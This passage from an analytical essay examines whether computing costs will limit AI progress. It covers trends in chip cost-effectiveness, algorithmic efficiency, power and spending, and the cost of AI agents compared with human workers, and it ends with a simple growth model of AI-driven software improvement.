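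The improvement Fu describes is limited, however. Raising utilisation in training from 20% to 60% would give developers a one-time tripling of the computation they get from the same chips. Training computation is growing fivefold each year, so that would cover about eight months of growth. Utilisation in inference has further to rise, but it is so low partly because of the memory problem Dettmers describes, which software can reduce but not remove.

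Dettmers accepts part of this. He thinks better software could let small organisations run a model with 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI runs its own. The two disagree mostly about how much another threefold or sixfold improvement is worth. Such an improvement matters a great deal to someone paying for abilities that models already have, but much less to a developer who needs five times as much computation each year as the year before.

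### Measured progress in chips

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds and purchase prices, so it leaves out the lower precision that developers now use for training and the cost of running the chips. Epoch AI's measure is better for testing Dettmers's claim. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. This largely removes the gains from cutting precision.

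On this measure, the performance that the average dollar bought grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while companies kept buying H100s. After they switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. The Blackwell GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective.

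Performance per dollar therefore did not peak in 2018, but Epoch AI's numbers partly support Dettmers. The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, was about ten times as cost-effective as the P100. That is an improvement of nearly 80% a year, probably due largely to Tensor Cores, a one-off feature. From the A100 to the GB300 in 2025, cost-effectiveness rose more slowly, by a factor of 3.6, or 29% a year.

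Longer records also show steady gains at fixed precision. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 36% a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that operations per dollar grew by 39% a year, doubling every 2.1 years.

Prices could fall somewhat even without better chips, because Nvidia charges a high margin. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the TPU figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, not what an outside customer would pay. Competition could pass some of that difference on to buyers as a one-time saving.

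None of these figures includes memory, which is Dettmers's main concern. In its 2024 edition, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reported that chip speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only every 4 years. At those rates, speed would grow 20-fold in a decade and memory less than 6-fold, as he would expect. More recent data point the other way. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a November 2026 index that measures how well hardware serves models by including memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The newer hardware could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of arithmetic.

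Chips are also becoming more energy-efficient. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers only leading chips, while the earlier analysis of a wider set found that efficiency doubled every three years, or rose about 26% a year.

### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computation to reach the same level of performance. If they can match last year's model with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled.

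*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is close to a factor of 3 a year. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI gave a central estimate of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 a year for catch-up progress, the fall in the computation that later developers need to match an existing model.

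The estimates differ partly because they measure different kinds of performance. Ho and colleagues measured loss, while others used test scores. Reinforcement learning and carefully chosen data can raise test scores without lowering loss much. Catch-up progress also benefits from distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers. Counting only the small model's training makes the efficiency gain look enormous because it leaves out the cost of the large model.

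MIRI's upper figure, a 60-fold efficiency gain each year, can't have held for long. After three years at that rate, a developer could now match the result of GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in about three days on a single H100, and nobody has reported anything close to that.

The lower estimates matter more for the cost argument, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Even a factor of 3 a year may depend on growing computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested some of the main innovations from 2012 to 2023 at small scale and used published estimates for others. Together these explained less than a hundredfold gain, while Ho's estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain for the period. They attributed most of the rest to the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with computation.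 If future innovations work the same way, algorithmic progress will slow when computation stops growing.

### Three ways to measure a falling price

Developers rarely publish how much computation their models use, so researchers often track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen test score. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a fixed score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. For models that match GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Lu cites a fall by a factor of more than 280 in two years, which is equivalent to a factor of about 17 a year.

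The price per token can mislead because newer models often write more tokens. If the price falls to a tenth but the model writes five times as much, the price of an answer only halves. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole test at a given score, and found that it fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition should keep prices closer to costs, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This left a fall of about a factor of 3 a year, which matches the estimate from Ho and colleagues.

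A third measure is the price of a correct result, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs 50 cents per correct answer, if the user can recognise a correct answer at no cost. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier research in which this price fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500 but only 3.23 on AIME 2024, a harder test. Small models soon become able to solve easy problems, but hard problems still need a large model or long reasoning. Headlines about prices falling a hundredfold are therefore a poor guide to the price of the most demanding work.

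Prices also depend on discounts and business strategy. Dettmers wrote in January 2026 that he could get frontier abilities for his students at 1% of the usual price by using a coding agent's service for ordinary requests. A provider that sells so cheaply may be making a loss and could raise the price later.

### Chips, power and money

Most of the growth in training computation has come from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training computation for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while its cost has grown 3.5-fold each year. Spending 3.5 times as much on chips that are 1.49 times as cost-effective buys 5.2 times as much computation, which is consistent with the reported growth.

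Training has grown faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training run used 1% of that stock and both trends continued, the largest run would not need the whole stock for another 11 years.

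The size of individual data centres could be a problem sooner. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. If each H100-equivalent delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site could do 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would require about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, which Colossus 2 could have supplied.

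By January 2028, a training run on the trend would require nearly 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by then, enough to finish the run in about seven months on the same assumptions. A developer could also connect several sites. But Epoch AI found that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than the trend in training compute. Developers have made up part of the difference by training for longer, but they can't keep lengthening their runs without delaying the models.

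Electricity supply is harder to expand. The International Energy Agency puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and its 2025 report *Energy and AI* projected about 945 for 2030. If AI computing kept growing 3.3-fold a year and chips became 40% more efficient each year, its electricity use would grow more than 70-fold in five years. If AI chips used a tenth of data centres' electricity in 2025, that growth would bring their use to about 3,500 terawatt-hours in 2030, nearly four times the agency's projection for all data centres. Power companies are unlikely to add that much in five years, so growth in total AI computing will probably slow well before 2030. Epoch AI expects the growth of training runs to continue until 2030, which is possible if developers devote a larger share of their chips to training.

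Money is less scarce for now. Fitch Group estimates that the five largest cloud companies will spend $750 billion on data centres this year, three-quarters of it for AI, according to *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026). Gillin also cites a survey in which three-quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities.

A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so opposition now would mostly affect 2028 and later. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote in November that the construction planned for 2027 is "largely locked in". It thinks that construction planned for 2028 is less secure and that a long freeze on permits in Texas is the biggest risk in the United States.

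Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, limited the supply of AI chips in 2025. There were enough processors. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, predicted that by 2030 the limit will be the machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. He thinks they could cap new AI computing at about 200 gigawatts a year. All the world's data centres drew an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025, so even a shortage of ASML's machines would leave room for a great deal of growth.

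### Cheaper computation and total use

When something becomes cheaper to use, people often use so much more of it that they save less than expected, or nothing. Economists call this the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

How much a lower price changes total spending depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If *p* is the price and demand is proportional to *p*^(−ε), total spending is proportional to *p*^(1−ε). When ε is above 1, a lower price raises total spending. If ε is 1.3 and the price of a token falls to a tenth, people use 20 times as many tokens and spend twice as much. If ε is 0.7, they use five times as many and spend half as much.

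Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. This suggests that cheaper tokens haven't left chips idle, though it isn't a clean measure of ε, because models also improved and agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that if these trends continue, a shortage is likely soon, especially for agents that work with long histories. Access to the best models would become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller ones.

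The rebound effect supports the cost argument because it means that efficiency gains won't free much electricity or many chips, and that a developer's customers compete with its researchers for computing power. But it also weakens the argument by giving developers more revenue to pay for the next model.

### One sum with three factors

Effective computation is the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. Its yearly growth is the product of three factors: how much more developers spend, how much more computation each dollar buys, and how much further better algorithms make that computation go. With recent growth in spending and chips, and Ho's estimate for algorithms, that gives:

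3.5 × 1.49 × 3 = 15.6 times a year

| Case | Spending | Chips | Algorithms | Growth per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends | 3.5 | 1.49 | 3 | 15.6 | 1.7 years |
| Chips stop improving | 3.5 | 1 | 3 | 10.5 | 2.0 years |
| Algorithms slow | 3.5 | 1.49 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 2.2 years |
| Spending slows | 1.6 | 1.49 | 3 | 7.2 | 2.3 years |
| Spending stops growing | 1 | 1.49 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.1 years |
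| All three slow | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 years |

The slower-spending case assumes that spending grows 1.6-fold a year, roughly the rate at which the large cloud companies' total investment has grown since GPT-4's release. A training budget that grows 3.5-fold a year takes up a growing share of that total, so its growth must eventually slow to about the same rate.

Chips contribute the least of the three. If they have essentially stopped improving, as Dettmers believes, a hundredfold increase would take about four months longer. Spending contributes the most and is the least sustainable. At the recent rate of growth, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion in 2026 to about $150 billion in 2030. Limited budgets therefore support the cost argument better than slowing chips do.

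Excess loss would keep falling even if computation grew more slowly. If spending stayed flat, effective computation would grow 4.5-fold a year, slightly less than the 5.3-fold that Lu's exponent requires to cut excess loss by 10% a year. If all three factors grew more slowly, excess loss would fall by about 6.5% a year.

These cases treat the factors as independent, but researchers need computation to test new algorithms, and some algorithms help only at larger scale. If spending stopped growing, algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, so the true result would fall between the last two rows. But Epoch AI's central estimate of 6 for algorithms would double the growth rate in the first row to about 31, and the uncertainty about algorithms is larger than the entire contribution from chips.

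### Dettmers's forecast a year later

Dettmers's claim that chips would no longer improve meaningfully looks wrong so far. Capacity for running agents has grown, and Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The third-quarter shipments had twice the total computing power because more of the chips were of a faster type. Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress, which is hard to defend given models' scores in 2026. Those scores don't settle the argument about scaling, though, because better methods produced part of the gain.

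He was closer to right about small developers. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months since January 2026, though the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. No small developer has built the best model, which he had suggested might happen.

Dettmers expects scaling to stop between December 2026 and December 2027. Epoch AI's November figures still show training computation growing fivefold a year, so the earlier date now looks too pessimistic. If SemiAnalysis is right about the construction planned for 2027, a physical halt before the later date is also unlikely, but delays in memory production or power connections could still prove him right. No one can tell before the end of 2027 whether the gains from connecting chips in racks will have run out by then, as he expects. Developers have to finish the data centres before they can train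 models on them, so it may take until 2028 to learn whether the largest new sites produce models good enough to justify their cost.

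## What a task costs when a model does it and when a person does

Premise 4 is that model labour stays expensive compared with human labour. The test is the cost ratio, which is the cost of the model's run divided by a skilled person's pay for the same task. If the run costs $6 and the person would be paid $120, the ratio is 0.05.

Ordinary office tasks cost much less when a model does them. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task. Agents running on an open framework cost $0.94 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.39 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, or about 4% and 10% of the human price. According to the paper, employers will see savings on this scale only once the agents' work is good enough.

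Suppose an employer lets the agent try a task once and pays a person to do it if the agent fails. If spotting a failure costs nothing, the employer saves money on average whenever the agent's success rate is higher than the ratio of the agent's cost per attempt to the person's cost for the task. At a ratio of 0.10, the agent has to succeed more than one time in ten.

### Ord's study of hourly costs

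Those agents were doing fairly small jobs. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) asks how the ratio of model cost to human cost changes as models take on longer tasks. METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, had been growing exponentially for years. But since GPT-2, models had also grown about 4,000-fold in parameters, and the number of tokens they generate per task had grown about 100,000-fold. If the tasks models can do get three times longer each year and cost three times as much, the ratio stays the same. If cost grows faster than task length, people may not be able to afford to use models for all the tasks that METR's record shows they can do.

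Ord first asked METR for its spending on each model, but those figures were a poor guide because METR runs every model until its performance stops improving, and often well past that point. He instead used a chart from METR's page on GPT-5, which plots the time horizon each of several models reaches against the money spent per task. The line for people is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task, while the models' curves climb and then flatten.

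He defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of using it on a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the number of hours a person would need for it. A $10 attempt at a two-hour task therefore costs $5 an hour, however long the model takes. Each curve has a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, which he places where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

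At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. All were cheaper than the human software engineers, who cost $120 an hour at best. The models were much more expensive near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its final plateau began. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. A task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate.

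Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at the sweet spots and at the saturation points. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that the cost of reaching METR's horizons is growing exponentially, that even the hourly cost is rising, and that some models now cost nearly as much as people. He infers that practical use will increasingly lag behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledges several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, he didn't plot hourly cost against release date, and he fitted no trend lines. Some curves jump at the end because the model didn't give its answer until then. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models also seem to have been estimates based on the older o1. Ord found these costs puzzlingly high and thought the true ones might be several times lower, so he warns against relying on the comparison with human wages at full horizon. A second METR chart, which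 counts tokens instead of dollars, shows the same link between horizon and usage but a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others.

### Redwood Research's reply

A long task takes more work than a short one, whether a model or a person does it. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that people who worry about rising costs often overlook this. Redwood sees no problem when a model's cost rises in proportion to what a person would cost for the same task. It is concerned about progress that comes from raising the ratio of model cost to human cost, because developers can do that only until the model costs as much as a person.

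According to the article, a model's cost rises in proportion to task length up to some point, just as a person's does. Beyond that point, each further gain in length takes disproportionately more computation. A better model reaches this point at longer tasks, so it can do more at the same low ratio of its cost to a person's. The article illustrates this with invented data, and its author only suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. It allows for exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably used much more computation relative to human cost.

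Redwood Research followed this up in 2026 and found that the cost ratio had not risen across successive models and was no higher on longer tasks than on shorter ones. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months, which is about a sixteenfold increase in a year. At Ord's human rate of $120 an hour, that cap is $3.75 for each hour of human work. On this evidence, very little of the recent growth in horizons depends on high spending.

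Part of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. METR (2026) distinguishes between the score a model reaches when further spending stops helping and the least spending needed to reach a chosen score. Ord's saturation points are close to the first. They show what it costs to get a model's best performance, which is always high if every curve eventually flattens. Redwood caps the ratio at a low level and measures how much a model can do for that money. Both trends can hold at once, because each new model may be very expensive at its own limit and still do cheaply what the last one could barely do.

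Ord and Redwood disagree about the ratio on longer tasks. Ord found that hourly costs rose with task length, while Redwood found no such rise. Ord compared a handful of models on one 2025 chart, and the most expensive were the ones with doubtful prices. Redwood followed the ratio from model to model, which is close to the comparison Ord said his own work lacked, so its result is the better guide to the trend. Earlier evidence also fits Redwood's result. METR's original paper on time horizons, since retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), noted that its agents used relatively little computation and could have used much more while staying competitive with human experts.

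Both analyses depend on METR's tasks, which software can score, and both use a 50% success rate. An employer also has to pay for the failed attempts, and usually for someone to find them.

### How failures raise the price

Ord had proposed a simple model of failure in May 2025. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, he suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls the way a radioactive substance decays:

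P = 0.5^(t/h)

P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which serves as its half-life. P halves each time t increases by h. An agent with a four-hour half-life completes 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 12.5% of twelve-hour tasks. Long tasks would follow this pattern if they consisted of many steps and a mistake in any one step ruined the whole task.

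The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter, which is close enough to the predicted third given the noise.

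Suppose an agent costs $5 for each hour a task would take a person, and has a four-hour half-life, meaning its chance of success halves with every four hours added to the task's length. A person costs $120 an hour and always succeeds. Suppose also that checking an attempt is free and the employer reruns the agent until an attempt passes.

- An eight-hour task costs $40 per attempt. The agent succeeds a quarter of the time, so it needs four attempts on average, which cost $160. The person costs $960.
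- A 24-hour task costs $120 per attempt. The agent succeeds once in 64 attempts, so the average cost is $7,680. The person costs $2,880.

The two costs are equal when 5 × 2^(t/4) = 120, at a task length of about 18 hours. The agent is cheaper for shorter tasks, often by a wide margin, but quickly becomes much more expensive than the person as tasks get longer than that, even though its hourly price is a twenty-fourth of the person's.

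Cheaper computing does little to move the break-even point. Halving the agent's price adds only one half-life, which moves break-even from 18 hours to 22. A tenfold price cut moves it to about 32 hours, while doubling the half-life moves it to 37. Developers who want agents to compete for long jobs gain more from making them twice as reliable than from making them ten times cheaper. Break-even also depends on the person's wage. Against someone who earns $33.54 an hour, the average American wage, the same agent breaks even at 11 hours.

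The employer can also divide the work. If the 24-hour task splits cleanly into three eight-hour parts, and someone can check each part before the next begins, the agent's average cost falls from $7,680 to $480. Employers can often do this with software that has good tests, but they may not be able to with other work, because a bad decision about the structure of a report or a building may show only near the end.

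### A gentler decline

The half-life model is probably too harsh on long tasks. Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data using the Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for things whose risk of failure changes with age. In terms of the 50% horizon, his curve is:

P = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early part becomes more likely to finish. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every language model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models failed less often overall, but their κ was no lower.

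Ord accepted the finding in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With κ at 0.6, the agent in the example completes 13% of 24-hour tasks instead of 1.6%. Its average cost per success falls from $7,680 to $915, and the break-even task length rises from 18 hours to about 51.

The same curve implies that the agent is less reliable on short tasks. Under the half-life model, an agent with a four-hour horizon can do tasks of up to three and a half minutes with 99% success. At a κ of 0.6, the limit is about 12 seconds. Hamilton's curve also fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has a different shape, and Ord notes that the two differ by a factor of 20 on the 99% horizon. Nobody yet has enough data to say how often agents fail at easy work, which is what an employer would most like to know before letting them do it unsupervised.

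κ may also not reflect how agents work. Ord pointed out in his half-life essay that some tasks may be harder per hour than others. Averaging easy and hard tasks produces a gentle decline in the success rate even if the risk within each task is constant. If tasks do differ in this way, running the agent again helps less than the formula implies, because a task it has failed once is more likely to be one of the hard ones.

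This problem doesn't change the break-even lengths. If a person takes over after one failed attempt, the agent is worth using on exactly the same tasks as with unlimited independent retries, but it saves less money. On the eight-hour task in the half-life example, a single $40 attempt followed by a person when it fails costs $760 on average. That is less than the $960 for a person alone but far more than the $160 with unlimited independent retries.

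The example also understates the cost of human work, because people fail too. In METR's data, the human testers succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and just over a fifth of 12-hour tasks. An employer who needs five attempts at $120 an hour to get one success pays more than $120 for each hour of finished work.

### The cost of checking

The figures so far assume that the employer can recognise a good attempt at no cost. Suppose instead that checking each attempt takes a person a tenth of the time needed to do the task. This adds $12 to the agent's $5 for every hour the task would take a person. The table shows average costs under both assumptions for the original agent, one with a 12-hour half-life, and one whose success declines more gently.

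| Agent | Checking | 8-hour task | 24-hour task | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-hour half-life | Free | $160 | $7,680 | 18 hours |
| 4-hour half-life | A tenth of task length | $544 | $26,112 | 11 hours |
| 12-hour half-life | Free | $63 | $480 | 55 hours |
| 12-hour half-life | A tenth of task length | $216 | $1,632 | 34 hours |
| 4-hour horizon, κ = 0.6 | Free | $114 | $915 | 51 hours |
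| 4-hour horizon, κ = 0.6 | A tenth of task length | $389 | $3,110 | 23 hours |
| Person | None | $960 | $2,880 | |

Checking now costs more than twice as much as the computing. If the computing were free instead of $5, the first agent's break-even point would rise only from 11 hours to 13. A longer half-life lowers both costs because the agent needs fewer attempts and the person has fewer to check.

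Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose the person wrongly approves one bad attempt in ten. On an eight-hour task, where the original agent succeeds a quarter of the time, 23% of the approved work is bad. On a 24-hour task, 86% of the approved work is bad, because nearly all attempts fail and the wrongly approved ones outnumber the good ones. Rerunning an agent until something passes is safe only when the test very rarely approves bad work.

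*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated teams of developers and agents. In most of its scenarios, developers cost more than agents, but bugs that reached customers cost the most. These results depend on what the simulation's designers assumed a bug would cost.

Waiting for an agent can also cost more than running it. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort cost an average of $1.24 per problem on a set of programming problems that it always solved. Counting the user's waiting time at the average American wage raised this to $4.62, which implies a wait of about six minutes. The $4.62 is an upper estimate, because the user can do something else while waiting. Even so, it would pay for only about eight minutes of work at that wage, so the model still costs much less than a worker who would need an hour to solve the problem.

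### What hard work has cost

Open mathematical problems are a good way to measure what difficult work costs, partly because checking a proof can cost almost nothing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours.

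Of five models, only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems. It solved one for $218 and another for $247, taking about 15 hours on each. The whole run, including failures, cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI then tried the problems again with larger budgets. Astra solved three more, and all attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

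| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt, while all 172 attempts at the others failed. This would be expected if the problems differ greatly in difficulty, but not if every attempt had the same chance of success of a few per cent. The successful runs cost little, and most of the money went on finding out which problems Astra could solve.

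At $120 an hour, $44,000 would employ a mathematician for about nine weeks. Nobody knows what a human solution to these problems would have cost. But Thomas Bloom, who chose them, required that each solution merit a paper in a high-level journal, and $44,000 seems cheap for that. The requirement to use Lean also raises the price. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

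Agents do worse when people have already spent years on a problem. In July, METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than an agent. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% reduction costs about $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents with up to $10,000 to spend had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Of the two best, GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR put the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000, so the agents were competitive only for a small first part of the work.

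A newer model did far better on fresh problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models and human experts design experiments for eight new machine-learning tasks, and the same coding agent carried out the experiments for both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts on the paper's measure of efficiency, and each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The tasks were designed to be quick to check, which favours the model. But NanoGPT is also easy to score, so this can't explain the whole difference. Better models probably explain some of it, as does the fact that the speedrun's contestants had already found the easy improvements.

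The cost also depends on the model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested several models on long AI research tasks in the summer of 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.790, and cost an average of $89.90 per task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 for $16.50, so Opus cost more than five times as much for a score about 2% higher. LongCat-2.0 scored somewhat lower than either and cost $3.90. Even $89.90 is less than the cost of an hour's work by Ord's software engineer.

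### The same ability a year later

Most of these prices are for work near the limit of what models could do at the time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that all the models in Ord's study were also among the best available when they came out. His data therefore show the price of each new ability when it first appears, but not how that price changes afterwards.

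Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* found about the same range for the cost of running whole tests. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

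Epoch AI imagines an AI model that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At the faster rate, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. If a person would charge $10,000, the AI model would cost five times as much as the person at first and half as much a year later.

Ord had already acknowledged that prices would fall after a wait, so the disagreement is about how long the wait is and whether it is growing. His most expensive case was o3, at 2.9 times the human rate. At Epoch AI's rates of decline, that ratio would fall to 1 in six to eight months. If the ratio for new abilities doubled each year, as it might if Ord is right about the trend, the wait would lengthen by about five months a year at the slower rate of decline. Practical use would fall further behind the frontier, but each ability would still become affordable. If Redwood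 is right that the ratio isn't rising, the wait isn't getting longer.

Epoch AI cautions that a model below a certain size probably can't be a capable general agent, however well its developer trains it. It adds that small models trained on the answers of large ones tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so its estimate of the fall in cost may exaggerate what employers save.

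The word "stays" in premise 4 is therefore hard to defend where computing is the main cost. The newest abilities can cost more than a person, and some will for a while, but the price of any given ability has been falling much faster than wages rise. The time people spend checking a model's work doesn't get five times cheaper each year, and an employer needs a lot of it when agents fail often, software can't test the result, or a missed error does serious harm. For that kind of work, model labour could stay expensive for years even if computing cost almost nothing.

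## Whether computing limits would stop AI from accelerating its own improvement

An employer loses money when a model costs more than the person it replaces, but a developer that uses models for AI research may accept a high price because the research can make the next model better and cheaper. Premise 5 is that a lack of computation would stall this cycle of improvement.

Dettmers grants that a superintelligence might use resources better than people do, but argues that it would still need exponentially growing resources to make steady progress. It would therefore fill gaps in what machines can do without starting runaway self-improvement. He doesn't expect it to speed up the development and manufacture of memory chips, or to find much to improve in the transformer or in the software that serves models. He says that switching to a new problem can restart progress, but that the gains soon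 shrink again.

### A model of the loop

Economists have a standard model of research that makes this argument easier to test. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much work developers can get out of a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let R be research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

The constant c sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

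If people do all the research and their number stays the same, only A changes in this formula. With β at 1, each doubling of A then takes twice as long as the last. To double A at a steady pace, a company has to keep multiplying its staff, which is Dettmers's rule.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. R then rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

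Progress speeds up if the ratio λ/β, called r, is above 1. This self-accelerating progress, which comes from better algorithms alone, is called a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work. In the table, β is set at 1 and the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
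|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 times | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.23 times | 15 years |

(A λ of 1.2 is unrealistic if researchers duplicate work, but a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 also give an r of 1.2. Each doubling then takes 0.93 times as long as the last.)

Dettmers's rule holds in every row. After each doubling of A, keeping up the pace takes 1.8 times as much research effort if r is 1.2, and 2.7 times as much if r is 0.7. But each doubling of A also doubles the research effort that the chips supply. Progress accelerates if this supply grows faster than the need for it. The rule describes only how fast the need grows, so it can't show by itself whether progress will accelerate.

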